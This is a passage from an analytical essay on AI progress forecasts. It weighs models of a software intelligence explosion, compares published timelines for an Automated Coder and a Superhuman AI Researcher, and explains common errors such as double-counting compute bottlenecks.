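The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

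Naam's evidence that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks could weaken the capability estimate. But at Tadepalli's central values, capability returns would fall below 1 only if the horizon took more than about 15 months to double. On METR's tests it has recently doubled every four or five months, which leaves a good deal of room for error. This margin is reassuring only if task length is a fair measure of difficulty, because AI could remain unable to do a short task that requires unusual judgement, however long its horizon became.

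The efficiency estimate has no such margin. Tadepalli counts only the growth in staff as growth in research effort. If we also count experiment compute, giving it Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and the returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8. The model leaves out experiment compute, so its results are best read as a forecast that assumes experiments are not the bottleneck.

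### Erdil and Barnett's case for hardware and broad automation

Writing for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy rather than research. They doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Forethought expects an improvement of at least several factors of ten.

In the worked example, if algorithms quickly became ten times as efficient and then returned to tripling each year, the six-year wait would fall to about five years. If they first became a thousand times as efficient, it would fall to about 2.9 years.

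Erdil and Barnett think progress depends much more on companies getting more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could help companies buy it. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. This is already happening within AI companies, even though AI's measured effect on the whole economy is small.

This process would be difficult to speed up quickly. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, it would have to grow about tenfold a year to save as much time as the tenfold gain in algorithms. Construction is slow, and local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore a better reason to expect later dates than to expect hardware to make up for the lack of a software explosion within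 a year or two.

### How current forecasts compare

Forecasts for AI research have changed a lot in one year. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model put the Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

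The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. It is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, but the group now expects it earlier than the date Kokotajlo forecast in April for the Automated Coder.

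| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Kwa's model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
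| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The first two rows come from a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Tripling the growth of effective compute would roughly triple the pace of progress, so METR's later estimate of a doubling at one company does not prove those forecasters wrong. The forecasters also answered more than a year before METR's assessment, and some would probably give higher figures now.

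The November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to pretraining its next model is about a tenth of the time between the forecast's publication and the end of 2027. A short delay at one company changes the date little, but the forecast would no longer apply if the whole industry paused for longer.

The forecasters changed their minds for several reasons, of which METR's report was the most important. thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* records that Eli Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The new forecasts are therefore largely interpretations of METR's finding and do not separately confirm it.

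The choice within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace matters a great deal. At the central estimate, AI is multiplying the pace by 1.7, which puts the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI is multiplying it by about 1.2. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's assumptions, reached a takeoff about two years after that level. Counting from November 2026, that would be late 2028. (The group has revised the model since, so the exact interval may differ.)

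Other observers changed their forecasts less. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's redacted report "is missing too much". That is a good reason to widen a forecast's uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the central date should be earlier or later.

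### Common errors

A common mistake is to count a shortage of compute twice. If AI supplies ten times the labour, then with equal weights, a σ of 1 and fixed experiment compute, algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast, and the six-year wait becomes 2.9 years. The 3.2 already accounts for the scarcity of experiments. A forecaster who then halves it because "compute is a bottleneck" gets 4.6 years.

The same mistake can make a forecast too early. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers all the improvement in Anthropic's models, including the part from larger training runs. Doubling the pace turns six years into three. Adding another half of the original pace for growth in compute, as if the estimate covered only algorithms, would shorten the forecast to 2.4 years.

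Forecasters can also confuse faster work with faster progress. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. With equal weights, fixed experiments and a σ of 1, algorithms improve twice as fast and overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. A six-year wait then falls to four years, rather than the year and a half you would get by dividing six by four. Todd reports a more cautious estimate for spring 2026, in which researchers were 1.6 times as productive and progress was about 1.2 times as fast. At that rate, the six-year wait would shorten by one year.

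A one-time gain can look like a new trend. On Anthropic's own index, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to bring six months of progress in two months. The six-year wait would fall to two years if progress stayed three times as fast, but only to five years and eight months if Mythos Preview was a single jump that saved four months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. The model was priced about five times as high as the one before, which suggested that it was much larger. METR's later data make a single jump less likely to be the whole explanation.

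Revenue, which the AI Futures Project now uses to estimate when AI will automate coding, can mislead in a similar way. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies that Todd tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's growth had sped up. It could fall again once Anthropic has no more customers to take from its rivals.
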